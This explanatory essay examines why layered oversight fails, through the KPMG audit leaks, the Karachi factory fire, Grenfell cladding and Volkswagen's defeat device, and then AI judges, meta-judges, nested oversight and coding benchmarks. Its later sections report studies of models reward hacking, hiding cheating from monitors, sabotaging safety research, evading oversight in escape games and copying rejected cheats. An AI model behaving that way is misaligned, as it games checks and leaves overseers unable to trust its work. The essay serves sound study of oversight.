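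The cases against individuals had mixed results. In January 2018 the SEC charged six accountants who had worked at KPMG, the PCAOB or both, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. Several pleaded guilty, and in March 2019 a jury convicted a former KPMG partner and a former PCAOB employee of wire fraud. But in December 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in an unrelated case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws, and the convictions were overturned as a result. The PCAOB (2022) separately fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved, which was the largest penalty it had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

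People inside KPMG, not the layers of oversight above it, stopped the scheme by reporting their colleagues. The PCAOB has since made it harder to alter audit files by cutting the time firms have to complete them from 45 days after the audit report to 14. The shorter deadline does not prevent leaks from the PCAOB's own staff.

### Pressure from above

The bodies that oversee the PCAOB can also weaken it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. Williams left that July. Kramer writes that the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. According to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, the board completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than the year before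 and the lowest number since 2021.

The new board has continued in the same direction. It proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, compared with about $400 million for 2025. The 2027 budget still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

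Logothetis says the changes will protect investors better. *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026) reports that he considers inspections the board's most important work and wants to modernize them. In a June 2026 speech published by the PCAOB, he said that inspections would concentrate more on firms' systems of quality control. This could use a smaller staff efficiently, since one flaw in a firm's methods can affect hundreds of audits. But inspectors who concentrate on quality control will be one step further from the accounts, because it is the firm's own check on its auditors, and at KPMG the people who ran that system used the stolen lists.

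Lawyers who advise companies and auditors expect a more lenient regulator. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* predicts milder inspection results and fewer enforcement actions. Another law firm, which Kramer quotes, told audit firms in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. Leniency might be an improvement if the PCAOB was too harsh before. But investors couldn't tell from a lower deficiency rate whether audits had improved, the PCAOB had stopped reporting trivial faults, or it had stopped reporting serious ones.

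Nothing in the law or the PCAOB's rules stops an audit firm from telling a client's audit committee about findings that the public never saw. Kramer suggests that committees ask their auditors which findings disappeared between the draft report and the final one, and why. He would also like Congress to ask whether people at the PCAOB and the SEC who used to work for the Big Four stayed out of decisions about their old firms. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, whose deficiency rate fell the most.

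## How did failures get past several layers of checking?

If the PCAOB's inspectors concentrate on audit firms' quality control, they will be following a trend that Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described in the 1990s. In *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that Britain had begun to audit hospitals, universities and companies' environmental records much as it had long audited accounts. Nobody could check everything these organizations did, so auditors checked their internal control systems instead. Power called this the *control of control*.

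An inspector could check a factory by asking whether it has a written procedure for maintaining its scrubber, whether someone signs the maintenance log, and whether a manager reviews the log. This is much cheaper than measuring emissions from the stack, and it makes some sense, because a factory with no procedure probably has a badly maintained scrubber. But a factory could pass all three checks and still switch the scrubber off at night.

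Power thought that audits also change the organizations they examine, which have to produce targets, procedures and records to make themselves auditable. Some set up an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, people reorganize their work around what auditors can check, which is close to what Campbell's law predicts.

In a later essay, *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts* (2000), Power was less sure how well the evidence supported his argument. "Audit" covered so many activities that it was hard to say whether they had all grown for the same reason, and the side effects were easier to illustrate than to measure. His account describes one way a chain of checks can fail, but whether real chains fail that way depends on what each layer looked at.

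### A certificate in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed 259 people, according to Forensic Architecture's *Outsourcing Risk*. Twenty-two days earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions and safety.

RINA, an Italian company, had audited the factory and issued the certificate. Above RINA was Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which accredits the companies that certify factories. Social Accountability International (SAI) is responsible for the standard. The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had separate audits. KiK writes in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent third party audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left".

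The building had one staircase, which heat and smoke soon made unusable, according to Critical Muslim's *Building Chronicles*. It had no emergency or external stairs, and the management had locked the doors that led to an adjacent building.

RINA maintained that the factory had complied with the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it pointed to photographs that appeared to show very different conditions afterwards. A change in conditions could explain the locked doors, because a manager can unlock a door for an auditor and lock it again later. It does not explain the missing emergency staircase, because a building without one in September presumably had none in July either.

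RINA also said that it had followed the accreditation rules, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose guidelines for multinational companies allow people to bring complaints. If RINA is right, that is more worrying than a careless audit, because any other certifier following the same rules could have certified the building too. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes the certificate as the result of auditing a company's policies, procedures and documentation. An auditor could read a factory's evacuation procedure without finding out whether hundreds of people could leave once smoke had filled the staircase.

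SAAS checked certifiers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*, which reproduces SAAS's statement, SAAS began to investigate this certification after the fire. There is no evidence in the published accounts that anyone from SAAS or SAI had visited the factory before then. The upper layers therefore depended on RINA's view of the building, which was wrong, out of date or limited to what the rules covered.

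In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that the factory's owners received no sentence. Arson would not excuse the audits, because people need a way out of a burning building however the fire started.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found that the flames spread so fast mainly because of the cladding. It consisted of 3 millimetres of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium.

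The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how this cladding, and insulation that also burned, came with reassuring certificates. The table shows what the main parties examined.

| Party | What it looked at | What it missed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Arconic, which made the panels | The panels in both of the forms it sold them for | It gave the certifier results for only one form |
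| Building Research Establishment (BRE), a test house | Full-size walls containing two makers' insulation | Whether each wall matched the description in the test report |
| British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier | Documents that the makers supplied | Any test of the form of panel used on the tower |
| United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredited BRE and the BBA | Mostly procedures and records | Whether the BBA's technical judgements were sound |

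Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat to a frame or have them folded into trays, called cassettes, and hung on rails. A French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic in December 2004, and the cassettes, the form used on Grenfell, did much worse. When Arconic applied for a British certificate, it supplied fire results only for riveted panels. The BBA never asked for results for cassettes, although some of its staff knew that the method of fixing could affect how such a product burned. Its January 2008 certificate did not distinguish between the two forms.

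The BBA was even less demanding with Kingspan, which made an insulation called K15. In October 2008, the BBA issued a certificate stating that K15 had achieved a particular fire rating, although no test data existed to support this. The certificate also advised designers to consult Kingspan before using K15 on buildings over 18 metres tall, which left the most important question to the manufacturer.

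BRE built a wall several storeys high in a hall, set a fire at the bottom and recorded what happened. But the customer decided what went into the wall, and BRE did not carefully check the wall against the drawings. Its staff in the hall had no training in reading architectural drawings, and sometimes the drawings arrived after the test. The insulation maker Celotex failed a test in February 2014 and passed in May with a wall that contained extra fire-resistant boards. BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that the hall's manager knew about them and had advised Celotex on how to improve its wall. He had received no training in impartiality, and no manager had discussed with him what advice he was allowed to give.

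UKAS is a good example of what Power meant. Its assessors checked whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers, but the contract with Arconic only named topics such as "behaviour under fire". An assessor could not tell from this what the BBA's staff should have done, let alone whether they had done it well. UKAS's policy was to assess each of the BBA's schemes every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the walls and cladding scheme only once, in 2009. It also planned to watch one of BRE's large fire tests every year from 2011 to 2016, but did so only in 2016. It rarely made unannounced visits.

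The government had better information than any of them. In 2001 it paid BRE for a large-scale test of similar panels with polyethylene cores, which produced results the inquiry calls striking. The responsible department did not publish the results, warn builders or find out how many buildings had such panels. It also kept a small-scale test as the main standard for external walls until after the fire, although BRE had known since 1991 that small tests could not show how cladding would behave on a tall building. Even an honest and thorough certifier who relied on that standard could have approved dangerous panels.

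### Volkswagen's test mode

Government laboratories ran their own tests on Volkswagen's diesel cars and still missed the problem. American rules limited these cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, because the gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. To get a model approved, a manufacturer ran a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds and stops and sent the results to the EPA. The EPA repeated the test on some models in its own laboratory, with its own instruments.

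Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States that passed this test but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software recognized the test from signs such as the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, since a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test and turned them down the rest of the time. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

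More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a car that performs well whenever it is on rollers will pass every one.

The EPA had dealt with the same trick in 1998, when it reached a settlement with seven makers of truck engines whose software cut back pollution controls at highway speeds. Regulators then began to measure truck emissions on the road, but they kept relying mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

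The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem almost by accident. It knew that diesel cars in Europe polluted more on the road than in tests, and hoped to show that American models did better under stricter rules. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them in California and elsewhere. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so a faulty analyser was unlikely to explain the results. The same Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers.

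Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. According to the statement of facts that it accepted when it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, the update also helped the cars detect more reliably when they were being tested in a laboratory. Volkswagen had first responded to a better check by improving its concealment. California retested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen confessed that September, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models without an explanation.

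Road measurements of diesel emissions had existed in Europe for years, but nobody had both the measurements and a reason to act on them. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre published results showing diesel cars far above their emissions limits. A committee of the European Parliament later criticized the Commission and national governments for failing to look for illegal software.

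### Would another layer have helped?

Extra layers of checking deal best with carelessness. Nobody at the BBA asked Arconic for a fire test of the cassettes, although asking required no special equipment. A second reader of the file might well have asked for the test, and UKAS could have been that reader if it had examined the technical work on individual products.

An extra layer of checking can catch a dishonest company if it gets its information from someone else, but it is much less useful if it reads only what the company has supplied. Arconic chose which test results to hand over, so everyone above the BBA would have seen the same incomplete file. In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative told senior colleagues by email that the company had been giving customers certificates for other products, to see if that would keep them happy. A certifier would never have received that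 email, but it could have asked the French laboratory for a list of every test it had run on the product.

When every layer uses the same method, the checkers' honesty and care make little difference. Diligent technicians in the EPA's laboratory got the same clean readings from a Volkswagen as careless ones would have. A different method helps, such as the town's air sensor across the road.

Most real failures have more than one of these causes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry accepted that manufacturers had deceived the BBA, but concluded that robust procedures would have stopped the deception from succeeding. It traced the weak procedures to the BBA's need to attract the customers whose products it was judging, so incentives of the kind Tirole studied made the carelessness worse. If two certifiers had competed for Kingspan's business, they might have been more lenient than one.

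People still dispute how much of the failure was due to dishonesty. In *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*, David Campbell (not the Campbell of Campbell's law) argues that the inquiry did not sufficiently distinguish between forms of non-compliance, and that this undermines the severity of its criticism of the manufacturers. The distinction matters for designing oversight as well as for assigning blame, because a regulator who treats a misunderstanding as fraud will hire investigators when clearer guidance might have been enough.

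### The checks that nobody writes about

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often layered checking fails. They are also weak evidence about why it fails. In all three cases, the people at the top never examined the product in ordinary use. But if nine in ten chains of checks had this weakness, including those that work well, three chains picked at random would all have it 73% of the time, even if it did no harm.

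Commercial aviation is probably the best system to look at next, because it has many layers of checking and a good record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a flight worldwide between 2018 and 2022. Between 1968 and 1977 it was one in 350,000, which makes flying about 39 times safer by this measure. Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement, so it can't all be credited to oversight.

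Aviation oversight also relies heavily on paperwork. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve many design details on its behalf, and its inspectors read airlines' maintenance records. Paper review alone therefore cannot be enough to make a safety system fail.

One difference is that an airliner crash is impossible to hide and hard to redefine. Airlines also fly often enough for changes in the crash rate to show. With more than 30 million flights a year, a fatal crash on one flight in a million would mean over 30 crashes a year, and people would notice within months if the risk doubled. Deadly cladding fires are much rarer. If Britain's dangerous buildings produced one every 25 years on average, there would still be a 67% chance of going ten years without any, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence of safety. Yet the inquiry found that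 the department had taken the absence of such a disaster in Britain as a sign that its rules worked.

Another difference is who investigates. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines crashes but does not certify aircraft or regulate airlines, so it can criticize the FAA without criticizing itself. It has the flight recorders, which record what the aircraft did independently of anyone's later account. It publishes its recommendations, and the government has to answer them within 90 days. Pilots and mechanics can also report mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme and gain some protection from penalties. Their reports provide information about near-accidents.

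Britain also had an investigator for building fires, BRE, which looked into major ones for the government, including fires in 1991, 1999, 2005 and 2009. But BRE also helped draft the fire-safety guidance and sold tests to manufacturers, and its contracts restricted what it could contribute to discussions. The inquiry found that BRE repeatedly declared the rules effective in its reports without a proper basis. People often said those fires had taught important lessons, but nobody at BRE could tell the inquiry what they were. After the 2009 fire, which killed six people at Lakanal House in London, a coroner recommended changes, but the department had no system for tracking whether it had made them.

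Layers of checking can fail in aviation too. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing did not fully explain the software to the FAA, which had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own staff. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The layers of approval worked no better here than at Grenfell, but regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, while Britain kept its inadequate cladding standard for 16 years after the 2001 test.

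So aviation's record is weak evidence for having many layers, but better evidence for finding out quickly when the layers are wrong. Finding out quickly is harder where failures are rare, slow to appear or easy to blame on something else, as with Volkswagen's emissions, where nobody could have traced a particular case of asthma to a particular car.

### Who found out

Fires exposed the weakness of the checks in Karachi and London, but in the London case the official checkers still missed an error afterwards. Four weeks after the Grenfell fire, UKAS sent assessors to the BBA specifically to examine the certificate for Arconic's panels. They required two corrections, one to statements about tall buildings and one to the name of the company, and the BBA had already spotted both. They reported that suitable test data supported the certificate, but missed that the data covered only riveted panels.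 The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, and his work there had been part of the single cladding assessment in 2009.

In 2021 another UKAS assessor, John Leadbeater, wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, and UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew the milder one too. UKAS says it has since changed how it carries out assessments.

The public inquiry did better because it had access to more evidence, and this had little to do with its place in the hierarchy. It could order witnesses in Britain to testify, and it worked with the police, who obtained documents from Arconic's offices in France, including internal emails that no certifier had seen. But it could not compel witnesses who lived abroad, and three of Arconic's current or former employees in France and Germany declined to give evidence in person.

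The survivors and relatives in Karachi who complained about RINA had no inquiry with such powers to support them. RINA reviewed its own work together with SAAS, its accreditor. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, produced the most detailed public account of how the building trapped people. It made a digital reconstruction for the ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany*, a project by human-rights lawyers supporting a claim against KiK. A German court dismissed the claim in January 2019 because it had come too late. Mediation with RINA also failed because RINA refused to sign the proposed settlement, which the complainants had signed. The Italian National Contact Point's *Italy* (2020) records that the conciliator's report will stay unpublished because RINA did not agree to release it. The OECD's summary of the case wrongly places the factory in Bangladesh.

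Exposing Volkswagen's cheating took both outsiders and the official chain of oversight. Engineers in West Virginia could show that the cars had high emissions on the road, but they could not make Volkswagen explain why. California's regulator could, because it had the power to keep new models off the market. According to the statement of facts, a Volkswagen employee also told Californian officials about the software in August 2015, against instructions from supervisors.

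Courts may still reveal more about Grenfell. In September 2026 the police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that the files cover 20 companies and 54 people, and that prosecutors have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary of the fire in June 2027.

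Reports from outsiders can also be hard to act on. In 2025 two campaigning groups, SwedWatch and AwazCDS-Pakistan, reported widespread abuses of workers in Pakistani textile factories. SAI (2025) promised more scrutiny, but it could not establish whether any of the factories held one of its certificates, because SwedWatch had withheld the factories' names to protect confidentiality.

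## What happens when AI systems judge AI systems?

Developers use evaluators' scores to train AI models, so an evaluator's mistakes can shape how a model behaves as well as let bad behavior through. Arconic, by contrast, had reasons to hide a bad fire test whether or not anyone checked its panels.

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. Next, it writes several answers to the same question, an evaluator scores them, and the training software makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The evaluator may be a person, an AI judge or an automatic test. People are slow and expensive, so developers often ask them to compare a limited set of answers and then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*A and *r*B, it predicts that a person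 will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A)). The reward model can then score a huge number of answers that no person has read.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes several variants. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others have an AI model make the comparisons, following principles that people wrote. All of them improve a measure, and developers have to check separately whether the outcome also improved.

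### The regress argument

Suppose the company with the AI-written billing program trains its model on the AI judge's scores, and the judge, which only reads the code, overlooks errors in the tax on refunds. There is an argument that adding evaluators will not solve this:

1. Training rewards the judge's verdict, not correct bills.
2. Where the verdict and the outcome agree, a model that writes correct programs earns the same scores as a model that writes whatever the judge approves. The scores cannot show which of the two the company has.
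3. A second evaluator might catch the refund error, which changes where the verdict and the outcome part. But its output is another verdict.
4. The model may therefore learn to satisfy the second evaluator instead of the first, and a third evaluator would only move the target up again.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work in which Baker and colleagues had a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs that it was cheating on coding tasks. The monitor could detect the cheating, but when its verdict became part of the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

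### Where the argument is weaker

Training rewards a verdict, almost by definition, but an evaluator can reach that verdict in better or worse ways. Running each program on last month's invoices would catch one that gets refunds wrong, provided last month had any refunds. A program could still pass by storing last month's totals and printing them, so the company would need to test it on invoices that the model had not seen. Those tests would miss far fewer errors than the judge's opinion did. Such tests are harder to arrange for work such as advice on a ten-year investment, where the outcome arrives too late to train on.

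How much an evaluator's blind spot matters also depends on how hard the task is to do properly. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming task, and the evaluator approves every correct program and a few wrong ones.

| Task and evaluator | Correct programs | Wrong programs approved | Share of approved programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, lax evaluator | 500 | 10 | 98% |
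| Hard task, lax evaluator | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Hard task, stricter evaluator | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Impossible task, stricter evaluator | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The lax evaluator does little harm on the easy task, but on the hard one a third of the programs it rewards are wrong. The stricter evaluator, which also produces only verdicts, cuts that to 9%. If no honest attempt can pass, training rewards only wrong programs, even if few of them pass.

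Scores cannot distinguish two models that behave identically wherever the evaluator looks, even if the models behave differently elsewhere. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a weblog post, quotes a study of models that learned to cheat during training. The models went on to other kinds of misconduct, including sabotaging safety research and framing colleagues. Telling a model that the cheating was acceptable reduced this other misconduct, so the same rewarded behavior led to different behavior elsewhere depending on the instructions.

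Generalization can also work in the developer's favor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied larger "student" models trained on the answers of smaller, less accurate "supervisors". Students can end up more accurate than their supervisors instead of just copying their mistakes, presumably because the training brings out things the students already know. Across 12 pairs of models, the students gained most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors.

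The regress argument therefore shows that good scores cannot guarantee a good model, but not that better evaluators are useless. A second evaluator helps to the extent that it detects what the first one misses, so its value depends largely on how similar AI judges are to each other.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

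A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the effective-votes formula the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%, even when they could use the correct answers.

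All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and all correct on 290 of them, so they gave the same wrong answer on the other 29. A company that asked a person to review only the disagreements would miss those 29 errors.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed about most. But the effective number of judges was also between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of language questions and on a test of choosing the better of two answers. For human annotators on the first set, it was 5.79, so people also share errors, but fewer.

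Choosing a judge from a different developer does not guarantee independence. Goel and colleagues measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. In the simplest version of such a measure, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by accounting for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

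Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's scores and a model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble one another, but every judge still gave similar models higher scores after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

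This can happen without favoritism in the human sense, because a judge without an answer key has only its own knowledge to go on and will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, newer models make fewer mistakes, but a judge of similar ability will miss a larger share of them.

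### Judges of judges

Some developers add a *meta-judge*, a model that evaluates other judges' verdicts. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this research. A meta-judge usually receives the original question and answer along with the first judge's score and reasons. Unlike an inspector who sees only the auditor's file, it can therefore check the original answer and may notice an error that the first judge missed. In one study in the survey, using meta-judges to filter verdicts raised precision by more than 15% on a test that covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

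In another study, a single model answered questions, judged its answers and then judged those judgments, and its developers used the results to train it further. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 test rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, but that test also relies on an AI judge, so the gain might partly reflect preferences the two judges shared. Progress slowed in later rounds. By the third, the model was still biased by the order in which it saw the judgments it was comparing, and it gave too many high scores when judging answers.

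Silva and colleagues consider meta-judges promising but warn that stacking layers of them has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check consistency rather than truth. Ulurmak and Kurban are also wary of having one model evaluate another and a third evaluate that evaluation. The results can become more consistent while drifting away from human judgment or the actual task. For example, if every judge scores fluent answers slightly higher than accurate ones, each layer can amplify that bias. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend comparing AI judges with people or with results on the task itself, because agreement among judges is not enough.

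People are also imperfect judges at the top layer of oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was usually but not always right, and asked them to assess its answers. In one study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In another, showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The participants generally lacked expertise in the subject, much like someone overseeing a model that knows more than they do.

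### Weaker models that oversee stronger ones

If models become more capable than any judge people trust, developers could have a trusted model check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a still stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested oversight and estimates how often it would work.

They had models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from evading oversight, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A guard rated *E*G beats an opponent rated *E*H with probability

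1/(1 + 10^((*E*H − *E*G)/400)).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins one time in eleven. Engels and colleagues also measured each model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models. They fitted curves relating general ability to skill in each game, and calculated how often nested oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

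| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent during a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Shorter steps are easier, but there are more of them. If skill in a game rises point for point with general ability and neither side has an advantage, one 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, but only 6% of the time together. If the game instead gives the checker a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps together 58%, and four together 52%. Extra layers help only if the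 game favors the checker, and even then only up to a point.

Debate did best because stronger judges made better decisions, while stronger debaters gained little when they argued against each other. That advantage would disappear if the debaters colluded. The estimates for the other games are less reliable guides to real oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing flaws that worked but no better at hiding them, and the flaws were simpler than those in real attacks. In Wargames, another AI model narrated the story and decided who had won. These figures make it hard to assume that a chain of overseers would be safe by default, although none of them comes from building such a chain and training models with it.

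### A benchmark with faulty tests

Automatic tests don't rely on a judge's opinion, but somebody has to write and check them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, shows how difficult this is. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix, which the benchmark tests.

An earlier version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark contained many faulty tests, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 problems and keep the sound ones. *SWE-bench Verified*, published by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that 93 developers took part and that three people reviewed each problem separately. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining problems had errors.

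OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500-problem benchmark. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail.

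The three original reviewers were probably not careless. A description and a test can each look reasonable, and the mismatch may become obvious only when someone writes a correct fix and it fails the test. The model's repeated attempts tested the benchmark again, and the engineers used the results to decide where to look.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and as of September 2026 Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

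The tests were also too lenient. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain projects in the benchmark to review 296 fixes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Some of the rejected AI fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do now.

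### Asking whether anyone would use the code

FrontierCode, an evaluation from the company Cognition, is meant to measure something closer to the outcome, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the standards. Tests check whether the code works, and an AI judge assesses qualities such as readability.

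The designers also test the graders with known answers. Each task's author submits a deliberately wrong solution to see if it passes, and a correct but unusual one to see if it fails. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. When a model writes its own tests, FrontierCode runs them on the original, broken code, where they ought to fail. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

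Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and stricter standards. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding problems in the originals. In one case, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security hole in a project's accepted code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the October 2026 launch, 45.5%.

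This is a better measure, but it is still a prediction about the code's future. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed all the right warnings, and FrontierCode failed it because the code could break if someone later changed how warnings worked. A maintainer might well object to that, but nobody waited to see whether it caused trouble. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, but this makes them harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* marks that version "Not enough info". Cognition also sells its own coding agent, so independent checks would be useful.

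### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

Evaluators' verdicts can influence other agents even without training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using programming problems in which one test was wrong. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

In many of the experiments, agents could read a record showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. These results come from different experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

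| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the tests had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves. In the economists' models, detection deters cheating because someone loses pay or a contract. Here a rejected agent lost nothing, and its teammates could still see in the record working code that passed the test. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, agents copied it much less often when it was labeled "rejected" than when it was labeled "accepted", but most still copied it. Agents seem to have taken the label as permission to cheat and used the code as instructions for doing so.

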